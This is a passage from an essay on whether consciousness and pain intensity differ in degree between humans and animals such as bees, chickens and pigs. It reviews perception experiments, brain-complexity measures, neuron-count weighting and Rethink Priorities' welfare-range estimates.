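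Lee's analysis offers a partial answer. If consciousness is integrated information, the grid has ten times as much of it, whether or not we can imagine that. Similarly, "twice as hot" had no clear meaning until physicists defined an absolute scale of temperature. But physicists could check that scale against the behaviour of gases, and nobody has a similar independent check on amounts of consciousness. The theory also makes a high score suspiciously easy to get. *AI and Consciousness* notes that, if the theory is true, engineers could easily design AI systems with arbitrarily high degrees of consciousness. The definition of Φ gives no reason to expect that such a system would feel anything good or bad.

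Global workspace theory is less straightforward. Lee compares the workspace, the central system whose information the rest of the brain can use, to a container. A creature with more information in the container is conscious of more, but this is only a difference in capacity. To be more conscious, it would need more of what makes something a workspace, and the obvious candidate is how widely the workspace makes information available. Degrees of consciousness would then be degrees of access, so a creature whose workspace served thirty other systems would be more conscious than one whose workspace served three, regardless of what either felt. Carruthers could resist this by saying that once information has crossed his threshold, spreading it further doesn't make the creature more conscious.

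On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the creature represents itself as being in that state, or is otherwise aware of it. In the simplest version, a creature either has such a representation or doesn't, and having more of them makes it conscious of more things but not more conscious overall. Degrees seem more natural if this inner awareness resembles perception. IAI's *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?* says that perception "certainly admits degrees", and awareness of one's own mind might likewise be clearer in some creatures than in others. The degrees would then measure how clearly a creature is aware of its states rather than how intense those states are, since a person can be very clearly aware of a mild itch.

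Panpsychists think that basic physical things such as atoms have experience. If their consciousness adds up the way mass does, large creatures have more of it than small ones, but a boulder also has more than a mouse. Panpsychists can avoid this conclusion by denying that the boulder as a whole has any experience, as Tye does for rocks. They then need to explain how the experiences of particles combine into one animal's experience, which Powell and Mikhalevich describe as an unresolved problem. Until somebody solves it, we can't tell whether a larger brain has more consciousness or merely more conscious parts. Ten people in a lift, for example, don't make up one person who is more conscious than each of them. Tye's own version of panpsychism doesn't seem to allow for amounts of consciousness, because what he calls consciousness* is all-or-nothing.

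So there are several scales, and they could rank the same creatures differently. A theory that identifies consciousness with integration may rank a simple grid above a person, while one that identifies it with access or self-awareness probably won't. "Humans are more conscious than bees" may be true on several of these theories, but its meaning would differ from one to the next.

### From more conscious to stronger pain

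Even if people are more conscious than bees on one of these scales, it doesn't follow that a burn hurts a person more. Integrated information theorists give one account of how much consciousness a system has and another of what its experiences are like. The severity of a headache seems to belong to the second, and nothing in the definition of Φ requires it to rise as a headache gets worse. Access has the same problem, since every system in the brain might be able to use the information that a shoe is slightly tight.

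Evaluative richness looks more promising because it concerns good and bad feelings directly, but it doesn't measure their intensity. Birch and colleagues define it by how many inputs an animal takes into account and how small a difference it responds to. A rat might distinguish fewer levels of pain than a person and still have a worst level that is just as bad. Richness can even fall as intensity rises, because severe pain tends to draw attention away from everything else. A person in agony may notice less of the world than she did an hour before and feel much worse.

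Self-awareness doesn't close the gap either. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* distinguishes having an unpleasant feeling from being able to reflect on oneself as having it. Reflection can make suffering worse, as when a patient dreads what her symptoms mean, or easier to bear, as when she knows the pain will stop in ten minutes.

Lee's metaphor suggests a premise that would make the inference work. Just as turning down a light dims everything in the room, a lower degree of consciousness might weaken all of a creature's feelings. The felt strength of a pain would then be *s* × *c*, where *s* is the creature's amount of consciousness and *c* is the strength the pain would have at *s* = 1. If a person has *s* = 10 and a bee has *s* = 1, a pain with *c* = 4 has a felt strength of 40 in the person and 4 in the bee. This hypothesis is coherent, but it isn't part of Lee's analysis,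 and none of the theories above implies it without a further account of pain. A pain's strength might instead be independent of the creature's degree of consciousness, as a table's size is independent of how brightly the table is lit.

Sedated patients often feel everything less, but being less awake doesn't reliably mean feeling less. Somebody half asleep can be terrified by a nightmare, and some painkillers reduce pain while leaving people wide awake. Sedation is therefore doubtful evidence for the scaling hypothesis. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that these cases change how awake a person is, or what she is feeling, but not her subjectivity. That may be true, but then sedation doesn't support the hypothesis either, and it is hard to think of any human case that would.

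A richer mind might also have more at stake because it can have more bad feelings at the same time. An animal that can be hungry, cold, lonely and frightened all at once might fare worse than one that can only be hungry, even if none of its feelings is stronger, which would give it a wider welfare range. Powell and Mikhalevich leave open whether richer experience gives an animal weightier interests. This argument is uncertain too, because feelings compete. An animal running from a predator may stop feeling hungry. If bad feelings mostly suppress one another, a person's worst moment might contain little more suffering than a rat's, even though a person can suffer in many more ways.

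## What experiments on perception and anaesthesia show

Psychologists have tested whether awareness comes in degrees by flashing images that people can only just see and asking how clearly they saw them. If awareness is gradual, people should report many experiences between seeing nothing and seeing clearly, and if it is all-or-none, hardly any. Other researchers have looked for a measure of brain activity that distinguishes waking from deep sleep and anaesthesia. None of these experiments measured how good or bad anything felt, so they are only indirect evidence about sentience.

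### Words that people either see or miss

The best-known evidence for all-or-none perception comes from the attentional blink, in which people who have to pick two targets out of a rapid stream of images often miss the second if it comes soon after the first. Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, asked people to rate how visible the second target was. The details come from a review by Windey, Vermeiren and colleagues (2014), *The graded and dichotomous nature of visual awareness*. The first target was XOOX or OXXO, the second was a number word, and the rest of the stream was four-letter strings of consonants. On two thirds of the trials, people also had to report the middle letters of the first target. They rated the word's visibility by moving a cursor along a scale with 21 positions, labelled only at the ends.

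The ratings gathered at the ends of the scale. Many would have fallen in the middle if the blink had made words look dimmer. People either identified a word during the blink as well as they identified words outside it, or didn't detect it at all, as global workspace theory predicts. The theory's supporters use "ignition" to mean the sudden spread of brain activity once an image is strong enough and has a person's attention.

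Sergent and Dehaene also ran a control experiment to check that the scale wasn't causing people to choose ratings near its ends. They showed a number word or a blank for between 14 and 86 milliseconds, followed by a mask, a pattern that interferes with seeing what came before it. The ratings at each duration clustered around a single value, which rose steadily with duration. So people will use the middle of the scale in some tasks. But the results also seem to show that a word can be partly visible, which is a problem for the claim that conscious perception is always all-or-none.

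The blink result has a mixed record. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* reports that Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn (2010), in *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink*, did not reproduce the gap in the middle of the scale. *The Attentional Blink Reveals the Probabilistic Nature of Discrete Conscious Perception*, which tried to avoid visibility ratings, found that changing the delay between the targets changed how often people saw the second one, but not how precisely they saw it. That supports the all-or-none view, because a dimmed experience should have been less precise.

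Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum*, disagree. They tested 112 adults on four tasks, including the attentional blink and masking, and could explain the answers with a model in which the signal varies along a single continuum. The model also fitted data from earlier studies better than the all-or-none models those studies had used. In a continuous model, a very weak signal produces answers so inaccurate that they look like guesses, so apparent guesses needn't mean the person saw nothing. *Two faces of perceptual awareness during the attentional blink* (2022) found both gradual and all-or-none awareness during the blink, so it is hard to treat the blink as settled evidence for either side.

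### Brief glimpses

The main evidence for gradual perception uses the Perceptual Awareness Scale. *Seeing without Seeing?* reports that the scale's designers showed people triangles, circles and squares for 16 to 192 milliseconds and let them choose their own way of grading what they saw. Everyone chose several grades, and they generally agreed on four. The scale runs from "no experience" through "brief glimpse" and "almost clear experience" to "clear experience". *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* describes a brief glimpse as a feeling that something appeared, without any content the person could specify.

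Overgaard, Rote and colleagues (2006) used this scale in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?* to challenge Sergent and Dehaene. They briefly showed people textures made of small slanting lines and asked which way the lines slanted and how clear the experience was. Visibility rose gradually with duration, though the rise took only a few hundredths of a second. The 2014 review reports that each additional 10 milliseconds made people four times more likely to give one of the top two ratings. This must refer to the odds, since a probability can't keep quadrupling. Somebody who gave one of those ratings 20 per cent of the time at one duration would then do so about 50 per cent of the time if the texture was shown for 10 milliseconds longer, and 80 per cent if it was shown for 20 milliseconds longer.

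Averages like these can also mislead. An average rating of 2.5 might mean that people usually saw somewhat clearly, or that they saw nothing half the time and saw clearly the other half. Individual ratings are more informative, and in this group of studies people used all four. They also tended to be more accurate at each higher rating, which suggests that the middle ratings reflected real differences in what they had perceived. In an fMRI study by Christensen and colleagues, which Windey and colleagues also describe, people used each of three ratings on about a third of trials. Activity in a network including parietal and prefrontal cortex varied with the clarity they reported, and was intermediate when they gave the middle rating.

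### Colours, numbers and words

Experiments that found all-or-none perception mostly used words and numbers, while those that found gradual perception mostly used shapes, colours and lines. Windey and Cleeremans (2015), in *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, propose that this difference explains much of the conflict between the results. In their example, the word BOW appears in red letters. A person who sees 5 per cent of it sees the same red as a person who sees 95 per cent, only less of it, but neither sees the word without seeing enough of all three letters. They therefore expect experience of simple features to grow gradually and experience of meaningful wholes to appear suddenly.

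An earlier experiment tested this idea by changing the task while keeping the images the same. Windey, Gevers and Cleeremans (2013), in *Subjective visibility depends on level of processing*, showed 20 people the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 in shades of red and blue, for between 10 and 80 milliseconds. In one half of the experiment people said whether the digit was red or blue, and in the other half whether it was smaller or larger than five. After each answer they rated visibility from 1 to 4. The researchers then fitted this curve to the results:

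f(x) = a + (b − a) / (1 + e^((c − x)/d))

Here x is the duration, a and b are the lowest and highest possible scores, and c is the midpoint of the rise. A smaller d makes the rise more abrupt, and as d approaches zero the curve becomes a step.

| | Colour task | Number task |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers | 78% | 80% |
| Average visibility rating | 2.28 | 2.30 |
| d for accuracy | 2.40 | 1.97 |
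| d for visibility | 1.80 | 1.45 |

The number task gave steeper curves, as predicted, although the two tasks were about equally difficult. But at its midpoint the visibility curve for numbers is only about 24 per cent steeper than the one for colours, and neither is close to a step. The statistical support is also weak. The reported p-values of 0.028 for accuracy and 0.046 for visibility correspond to one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would give roughly 0.056 and 0.092. Windey and colleagues also acknowledge that curves averaged over many trials can't establish whether individual experiences are gradual.

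Their later experiment with 14 people avoided that problem by using a single duration. The researchers showed coloured words for 50 milliseconds and asked either what colour the word was or whether it named an animal or an object. People used a three-point scale to rate how fully they had identified the word. In the colour task, accuracy rose gradually with the rating. In the word task, people were guessing when they gave the lowest rating and were right about 90 per cent of the time when they gave the middle or highest rating.

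Windey and Cleeremans think this suggests that people either saw the word or didn't, even though they used the middle rating. They may have felt obliged to use the whole scale, or used the middle rating when they had seen only some letters. Alternatively, people may have recognised the word equally well in both cases but seen it less clearly in one of them, which would make recognition all-or-none and clarity gradual. The task also seems to matter in ways other than its level of processing, since *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load* found more gradual awareness when people had more to do at the same time.

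### Less awareness, or awareness of less

Someone who reports a brief glimpse of an image might be only slightly aware of it, or fully aware of a very faint impression. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* argues that current methods can't distinguish these possibilities. The ratings therefore don't answer the objection that being conscious of more isn't the same as being more conscious.

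The all-or-none results are just as limited. A person who misses a word during the attentional blink is still awake and still sees the letters around it. The experiment tests whether one word enters her experience, so even a sharp result wouldn't show a sharp boundary between creatures that have experiences and those that don't. A gradual result wouldn't show that the boundary is blurred either, since even a faint glimpse may be a definite experience.

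### Measuring the brain's response to a pulse

To measure the perturbational complexity index, which doesn't depend on what people say they see, researchers stimulate a patch of cortex with a magnetic pulse through the skull and record the electrical activity that follows. They then calculate how far the record can be compressed, as *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* explains. The record compresses well if the response is confined to one spot, because most of the record is then blank, or if every area does the same thing. The index is high only if the response is both widespread and varied.

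In awake people, the pulse produces activity that spreads between brain regions, while in non-REM sleep, which includes the deepest sleep, the activity stays where the pulse landed, according to *Assessing Consciousness through Neurofeedback and Neuromodulation*. General anaesthetics such as propofol also make the response simpler. Ketamine is an exception. People who take enough of it stop responding to the world, but their brains' responses remain complex, and they often report vivid dreams afterwards. The index therefore seems to track whether people are having experiences better than their behaviour does.

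Doctors would like to use the index on patients who can't communicate. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* tested it on 24 people with severe brain injuries, using a cut-off that researchers had already validated on a benchmark group. Twelve were minimally conscious, meaning they showed slight signs of awareness, and 11 of them scored above the cut-off, a sensitivity of 92 per cent. With so few patients, one more miss would have reduced that to 83 per cent. Another 11 patients were awake but showed no signs of awareness. Seven of them scored at or below the cut-off and four above it. Those four may have had experiences that nobody could detect at the bedside, or the index may have misclassified them.

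The patient study tested whether the index could separate people with signs of awareness from people without them, not whether a higher score means more consciousness. A thermometer can likewise help identify who has an infection without measuring how severe it is. Minimally conscious patients tend to have simpler responses than healthy people, but this could mean that they are less conscious, that they experience fewer things, or that their consciousness comes and goes.

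*Do we need a theory-based assessment of consciousness* favours an explanation of this sort, arguing that from the inside a person is either aware of something or not. This argument relies on introspection, which is least reliable in the states at issue, since a barely conscious patient can hardly examine her own experience. The index doesn't resolve the disagreement, because both sides can accept all the measurements.

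### The 2025 test of ignition

Brain recordings have also produced evidence both for and against the view that conscious perception comes in degrees. *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues, 2021), a study of hearing, reported a split between two patterns of brain activity that appeared whether or not people said what they heard. *Early Local Activity in Temporal Areas Reflects Graded Content of Visual Perception*, by contrast, links early activity in one part of the brain to gradual differences in what people see.

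The largest test of ignition is Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues' *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed in advance which results would count against each theory. As *Beyond Cortical Signatures* describes, the team then recorded brain activity in 256 people using fMRI, magnetic sensors outside the head and electrodes inside the skull.

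Workspace theory predicted ignition in the prefrontal cortex when an image disappeared as well as when it appeared, because the person's experience changes both times. The team found strong prefrontal responses when the image appeared but no ignition when it disappeared. Poor equipment is an unlikely explanation, since other parts of the brain responded clearly to the disappearance. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchronised activity within the back of the cortex, and the team didn't find that either. The researchers declined to declare either theory false, and supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data.

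Carruthers relied on ignition when he argued that adult humans' mental states are either conscious or not. If experience can change without ignition, the suddenness of ignition doesn't show that experience is all-or-none. A defender of global workspace theory could reply that people barely registered the disappearance, so there was little for the workspace to broadcast. The test compared images appearing and disappearing rather than faint and clear images, so it provides no direct evidence that awareness is gradual.

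### From people to bees

All of these studies compare experiences or states within human beings, so they can't show that a bee feels less than a person. We can't infer how strong a bee's experiences can become from how gradually human experiences begin. If a person's awareness of slanting lines does fade in gradually, a bee's awareness might do the same and become just as strong. If words enter human experience all at once, a bee's experiences might also arrive all at once and still be much weaker than ours.

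The methods are also hard to apply to other animals. A bee can't rate what it sees, and researchers validated the cut-off for the complexity index on people. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* describes how to test the two theories in mice and non-human primates. Such tests could show whether a mouse's brain has something like human ignition. But to infer how much a mouse can suffer, we would also need to know how ignition relates to the strength of pain, which even the human experiments haven't established.

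## The case that larger and more complex brains feel more

Experiments on people can't tell us how strongly a mouse feels, so the case for giving larger brains more weight relies mostly on what those brains contain and can do. On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes a simple argument from the researcher and podcaster Robert Wiblin. It compares a mouse with Mouse+, an animal that has the same brain plus a lot of extra machinery. Mouse+ can do everything the mouse can and more. Wiblin suggests that the extra features should perhaps count for something.

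This argument is appealing because it doesn't require a way to measure consciousness. But "more than nothing" could be a tiny amount, and the effect depends on what the extra machinery does. If it improves Mouse+'s sense of direction, an electric shock may hurt as much as before, but if it dampens pain, the shock will hurt less. The argument works best when the machinery adds new pleasures and pains and leaves the old ones unchanged. The argument also doesn't directly rank a person above a mouse, because a person lacks some of the mouse's abilities, such as its keen sense of smell.

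The philosopher Peter Vallentyne argued in 2005 that humans presumably have a much greater capacity for pain and pleasure than mice, because they have more of the relevant neurons, neurotransmitters and receptors. Tomasik adds that people have about a thousand times as many neurons as rodents. Their hedonic hotspots, small brain regions involved in pleasure, are also about a thousand times larger, at roughly a cubic centimetre compared with a cubic millimetre. The difference in hotspot size partly answers the objection that the extra human neurons are mostly for things like language. But a larger region needn't produce a proportionally stronger feeling, just as using a thousand thermometers instead of one doesn't make the recorded temperature a thousand times higher.

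Larger brains also do more things at once. Tomasik thinks there is a sense in which mental processes "happen more" in a larger animal, even if the added neurons only supply finer sensory detail or control more muscle fibres. By his analogy, someone who cared about the success of companies would probably care more about General Electric than about a start-up with two employees, because more is going on in it. Similarly, someone who valued a large painting for its own sake wouldn't expect cutting it into four to quadruple its value.

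The comparison with companies assumes that more brain activity means more pain, just as more sales usually mean more success for a company, but this may not be true. Some supporters of global workspace theory think that consciousness requires high bandwidth, meaning the capacity to send a lot of detailed information to many parts of the brain. They suggest that people can see a single faint star on a dark night because their cortex is so large and well connected. Tomasik notes that lower bandwidth might mean less consciousness, or it might only mean lower resolution. If it only means lower resolution, a pain could be less detailed without being weaker.

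A more ambitious argument depends on what consciousness is. In Tomasik's view, the concept covers a bundle of abilities, which he illustrates with a formula:

degree of consciousness = learning ability + memory capacity + information integration + … + higher-order thoughts

More complex brains usually have more of these abilities, and have them to a greater extent, so they score higher. For instance, animals that recognise themselves in a mirror plausibly have more self-awareness than those that don't. Tomasik also considers whether consciousness depends on one crucial ability or computation. The degree of consciousness would then be 1 in a brain that had it and 0 in any other. A complex brain would be more likely to have it, but a bee that had it would be just as conscious as a person.

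If consciousness is a bundle of abilities, complex brains have more of it. But being more conscious, in this sense or others, doesn't imply feeling stronger pain. A better memory, for example, makes a brain more conscious in this sense even if its pain stays the same.

### Weighting by neurons in practice

People often use neuron counts to compare animals in real decisions because estimates exist for almost any species. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, used them to compare beef with chicken. Adam Shriver quotes his figures in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*. The average cow provides 405,000 calories of meat and the average chicken 3,000. Alexander estimated that eating equal calories of beef and chicken killed about 0.3 cows and 42 chickens a year, while eating only beef would kill about 0.6 cows.

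Alexander then allowed for the possibility that a cow feels more than a chicken. He put cows at about six times as many cortical neurons as chickens, though the cow figure came from other ruminants of similar size. He thought most people value a cow about ten times as much as a chicken, and he rounded the weight up to 20. At that weight, an all-beef diet kills the equivalent of 12 chickens a year, while an all-chicken diet kills 84. (He puts the saving at 60 chickens, but these figures give 72.) A cow provides 135 times as many calories as a chicken, so beef does better on this measure at any weight below 135, and the exact number of neurons makes little difference to the choice.

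When welfare is weighted by neuron count, the choice between helping people and helping animals can be close. Shriver gives averages of 86 billion neurons for a human and 220 million for a chicken, a ratio of about 390 to 1. He imagines choosing whether to raise the welfare of 10 people or 5,000 chickens from 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale. After weighting, the people gain 10 × 2 = 20 units, and the chickens gain 5,000 × 2 ÷ 390, or about 25.6. Shriver gives the chickens' total as 12.82 and concludes that helping the people is better, but he seems to have left out the two-point gain. The options are equally good at 3,900 chickens, so helping 5,000 is slightly better than helping the people.

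Few people who use neuron counts think neurons matter in themselves. Shriver reports that Budolfson and Spears compare neuron counts to consumption, which economists use as a rough measure of how well off people are. The philosopher William MacAskill called neuron weighting a "very rough heuristic" in a draft of *What We Owe The Future*. He tentatively concluded from it that the weighted interests of all farmed animals are fairly small compared with those of humans. Shriver agrees that neuron counts are better than the usual practice in economics, which gives animals no weight at all. But almost any modest positive weight would also be better than none, so this isn't a reason to prefer neuron counts to other measures.

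### Whether more neurons mean stronger feelings

Shriver's report is part of the Moral Weight Project at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of helping people and animals. He found surprisingly few explicit arguments that more neurons mean more moral weight. One possible argument is that animals with more neurons are more intelligent and that more intelligent animals matter more. He doubts both claims. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, which counts against the first. Brain size relative to body size is no better a measure of intelligence, since shrews have a higher ratio than people.

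Neuron counts rank humans above chimpanzees, chimpanzees above dogs, dogs above chickens and chickens above fruit flies, as most people would. Shriver notes that a ranking by cuteness would also match many of our intuitions, with chimpanzees above pigs, pigs above chickens and chickens above shrimp. Agreement with intuition is weak support for using neuron counts if biases such as a preference for cute animals shape our intuitions about which animals matter.

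The number of neurons is an incomplete measure even of how much information a brain can process, which also depends on how many connections the neurons have, how far apart they are, how fast signals travel and how often each neuron can fire. Smaller brains have some advantages because their signals travel shorter distances and their tissue can sustain more activity for its size. Researchers can't yet measure all of this for a whole brain. Neurons are easier to count, but their number isn't what supporters of neuron counts usually think matters.

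The inference from intelligence to moral weight is even weaker. Few people think a child's pain matters less because she would score lower than an adult on an intelligence test.

Another possible argument, which doesn't depend on intelligence, is that more neurons make feelings stronger. Shriver describes one study in which healthy volunteers developed more grey matter in several brain regions after eight days of painful stimulation, and another in which people with a thicker cortex in certain regions were more sensitive to heat or cold. But studies of chronic pain more often find reduced volume in regions associated with pain. Pain doesn't simply increase brain activity, either. In 2013, Wager and colleagues trained a program to recognise acute pain in brain scans with over 90 per cent accuracy, and it relied on decreases in activity in some places as well as increases in others.

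This evidence doesn't support neuron weighting, but it isn't strong evidence against it. Two healthy adults differ far less in neuron count than a person and a chicken do, so even if pain were strictly proportional to neuron count, it would differ only slightly between people. Those differences would also be hard to detect, because people usually rate pain relative to the worst they can imagine. Someone with 10 per cent more neurons might feel everything 10 per cent more strongly and still rate her worst pain ten out of ten.

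Shriver's thought experiment is a bigger problem for strict proportionality. It replaces one direct connection in a small circuit with a chain of five extra neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The circuit now has 62.5 per cent more neurons but still gives the same output for every input. It would be strange if a pain that depended on this circuit became 62.5 per cent worse.

Shriver accepts that brains tend to remove redundant neurons, so the extra neurons in a real animal mostly do something. But then what they do seems to matter more than their number. This reasoning appeals most to functionalists, who think mental states depend on what a system does. Someone who thinks pain simply is a certain kind of physical activity could accept that the longer circuit feels more, but would still need to say which neurons count, because many contribute only to experiences that are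 neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

A more promising possibility is that extra neurons increase evaluative richness by adding grades of good and bad. According to Shriver, an unpublished draft by Henry Shevlin suggests that the new grades could either fit between the old extremes, like millimetre marks added to a centimetre ruler, or extend beyond them, like a longer ruler. Only the second would widen the welfare range, and Shriver sees no particular reason to expect it.

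### What larger brains do with their neurons

Bees have fewer than a million neurons, but Rethink Priorities mentions evidence that they play, adapt their behaviour flexibly and recognise objects across different senses. Chittka and Niven (2009) write in *Are bigger brains better?* that attention, a sense of number and something like sorting things into categories may need very few neurons.

Large animals have larger brains partly because they need larger neurons for basic physical reasons. Chittka and Niven also say that larger brains repeat the same circuits more often, which makes the senses more precise, adds detail to perception, and allows more parallel processing and storage. They doubt that these advantages produce the new kinds of behaviour people often expect from larger brains, and suggest that how a brain is organised into parts and connected may matter more.

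These findings count against using neuron numbers to measure an animal's abilities, and anyone who thinks those abilities matter could test for them directly. But the findings fit the argument from parallel operations quite well. A person's brain may contain many copies of circuits that a bee also has, and those copies would be part of what "happens more" in the larger brain. The extra copies might make a feeling stronger or only more precise, like the thousand thermometers. Tests of what bees can do don't distinguish between these possibilities.

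Tomasik thinks the efficiency of small brains is a reason to give them more weight per neuron than large ones. He suspects that people use a larger share of their neurons than bees do for things other than pain. Large bodies also take more neurons to run, which may account for much of an elephant's extra brain. Bees evolved to make do with little tissue and energy, while human brains are probably bulkier and less efficient. He compares the two to a hearing aid and a supercomputer, which could both run the same program for processing sound. The supercomputer's size is irrelevant if what matters is the number of times the program runs.

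He also thinks that individual neurons may matter more in a smaller brain, just as one employee usually matters more to a start-up than to a large corporation. He quotes a survey that counted 59 distinct behaviours in honeybee workers, 22 in moose and 123 in bottlenose dolphins. These counts depend on how finely researchers divide behaviour. For example, removing dead bees from the hive and biting an intruder count as separate behaviours. Even so, it would be hard to divide behaviour so that the counts matched the differences in neuron numbers.

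If these points about efficiency are right, weight should rise more slowly than the number of neurons, which means a size exponent below 1, but they don't show how far below. A human has about 100,000 times as many neurons as a cockroach, and Tomasik suggests an exponent of 2/5 based on his intuition that the human matters at most 100 times as much.

### Scoring animals by what they can do

Rethink Priorities tried to estimate welfare ranges from a much wider set of evidence. It assumed that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect welfare, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them. Under those assumptions, an animal can count for less than another only if it feels less.

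Nobody can measure the strength of a hen's pain directly, so the researchers started with theories about what pleasure and pain are for. Good and bad feelings might motivate an animal, give it a common scale for comparing options or help it learn. The team listed over 100 traits that might show how well an animal does these things and searched the literature for evidence of them in 11 farmed species. The traits included parental care and reversal learning, in which an animal stops responding to something that used to bring a reward and switches to something else.

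The team then turned this evidence into numbers, as Laura Duffy explains in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*:

1. For each trait, reviewers judged how likely it was that the species had it. "Lean yes", for example, meant a probability between 50 and 75 per cent.
2. A program picked a probability from that range and used it to decide at random whether the animal had the trait, scoring 1 for yes and 0 for no. It repeated this 10,000 times.
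3. The program added up the scores, giving five times as much weight to the traits the team was most confident mattered.
4. It converted the total into a welfare score and divided this by the score for a human, who was assumed to have every trait.
5. Finally, it adjusted the result for how quickly the animal might experience time and multiplied it by the probability that the animal is sentient.

The formula in the fourth step greatly affects the result. An animal with half the human total gets a welfare range of 0.5 if the formula uses the total as it is, but only 0.125 if the formula cubes it. The team used eight models with different formulas or sets of traits, plus a ninth that used only the number of neurons, and gave all nine an equal chance of being right.

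The adjustment for time uses flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady. Some animals still see flicker at rates where people see a steady light, which might mean they fit more experience into each second. The team gave this a 28 per cent chance of mattering.

The estimates below come from Rethink Priorities and are relative to a human value of 1. Most of the neuron ratios are Duffy's. Her ratio for bees, 0.0000013, seems too low, so the table instead divides Tomasik's figure of 950,000 neurons for bees by Shriver's figure of 86 billion for humans.

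| Species | Median estimate | 5th to 95th percentile | Neurons relative to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 | 0.0054 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 | 0.0024 |
| Octopus | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 | 0.0054 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 | 0.00016 |
| Bee | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 | 0.000011 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 | 0.00016 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 | 0.000001 |
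| Black soldier fly | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 | 0.000004 |
| Silkworm | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 | 0.00001 |

The median for pigs is about 100 times their neuron ratio, the median for chickens about 140 times, and the median for bees over 6,000 times. These medians already account for the chance that the animal isn't sentient. Duffy gives a median probability of sentience of 97 per cent for pigs but only 42 per cent for bees. The estimate of how strongly bees feel, assuming they are sentient, would therefore be higher than their median of 0.071.

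The low ends of the ranges for pigs and chickens come from the neuron model. The team gave it a one-in-nine chance of being right, which is enough for its results to set the fifth percentile. In Duffy's results, leaving it out raises the fifth percentile for pigs from 0.005 to 0.199, but the median only from 0.512 to 0.565. Someone who thought the neuron model was more likely than not to be right would get a median of about 0.005 for pigs. So the published medians are well above the neuron ratios partly because the team gave the neuron model so little weight.

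Rethink Priorities warns against concluding from its figures that one person equals three chickens. The estimates compare the strength of feelings at a moment and don't account for lifespan. An animal with half the human welfare range and a lifespan of 10 years would have a sixteenth of the lifetime capacity for welfare of a person who lives for 80. Assuming that the animals are sentient and only pleasure and pain matter, the organisation is 65 per cent confident that the welfare ranges of humans and the farmed vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of each other. It is 60 per cent confident that the invertebrates' ranges are within a factor of 100 of those of the farmed vertebrates.

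### How much the estimates can tell us

It isn't clear that the traits measure the strength of feelings. Rethink Priorities says that humans seem to have a much greater variety of good and bad experiences than other animals, but that this variety probably doesn't matter given its assumptions. A long list of abilities could easily measure variety instead. Somebody who lost part of her memory would have fewer of the abilities that might appear on such a list, but few people would expect her to feel a toothache less. Shriver's complaint about neurons therefore also applies to many of the traits. Rethink Priorities admits that it has no independent way to check its estimates.

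The scoring is also crude, because it treats each trait as present or absent even when animals have it to different degrees. Rethink Priorities says its results could change significantly if reversal learning turned out to have ten levels and shrimp reached only the second. This problem probably favours simple animals, since a basic version of a trait can get the same score as a sophisticated one. But the list contains no trait that humans lack, so on the simplest models no animal can score higher than a human before the adjustment for time.

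Missing evidence can cause errors in both directions. The Rethink Priorities team counted unknown traits as absent, which lowers the scores of little-studied animals. Many of the traits we know least about are emotional ones, which seem especially relevant to strength of feeling. But Rethink Priorities says that researchers rarely find evidence that an animal lacks a trait, so the published record may make animals look more capable than they are. It thinks it might be reasonable to reduce its estimates by 25 to 50 per cent to account for this, but not by 90 per cent.

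Rethink Priorities finds some of its own results implausible, such as bees having a wider welfare range than salmon. It left this result unchanged because the plausible ranges overlap, people may be biased towards vertebrates, and it saw no principled way to correct the scores. That seems reasonable for a method meant to test intuitions, but it also shows that the order of the medians is weak evidence of which animals have wider welfare ranges.

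The percentiles in the table don't include all of this uncertainty because, as Duffy says, they assume the method is broadly right. They also leave out the possibility that a large brain contains many separate minds. The assumption that only pleasure and pain matter may be a smaller problem. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that other theories of welfare would probably change the estimated differences between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten, because most of them also treat pleasure and pain as a large part of welfare.

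The project later became an Oxford University Press book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, whose web page calls its results "tentative, proof-of-concept". Rethink Priorities says the book keeps the same basic method but explains its limits more fully. Bob Fischer, who edited it, still thinks many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than human pain. He expects the figures to change as researchers learn more. New evidence about which traits animals have would change their scores, but only a better theory of pain could show whether those scores measure how much the animals can suffer.

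## The case that small minds feel as strongly as large ones

Neuron counts and Rethink Priorities' trait scores both place a bee well below a person. On the rival view, a bee in the worst pain it can feel is as badly off as a person in the worst pain a person can feel. In *Measure for Measure*, Isabella tries to console her condemned brother by telling him that a beetle underfoot "finds a pang as great as when a giant dies", which implies that dying hurts a giant no more than it hurts a beetle. Philosophers who argue for equality between humans and animals rarely go this far, and most mean something else by equality.

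### Three kinds of equality

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer argues for equal consideration of equal interests, so a pain of a given strength and duration counts the same whether a person, a pig or a bee has it. The principle does not imply anything about how strong a bee's pains are. Singer pointed out that a slap a horse would barely notice could badly hurt a baby.

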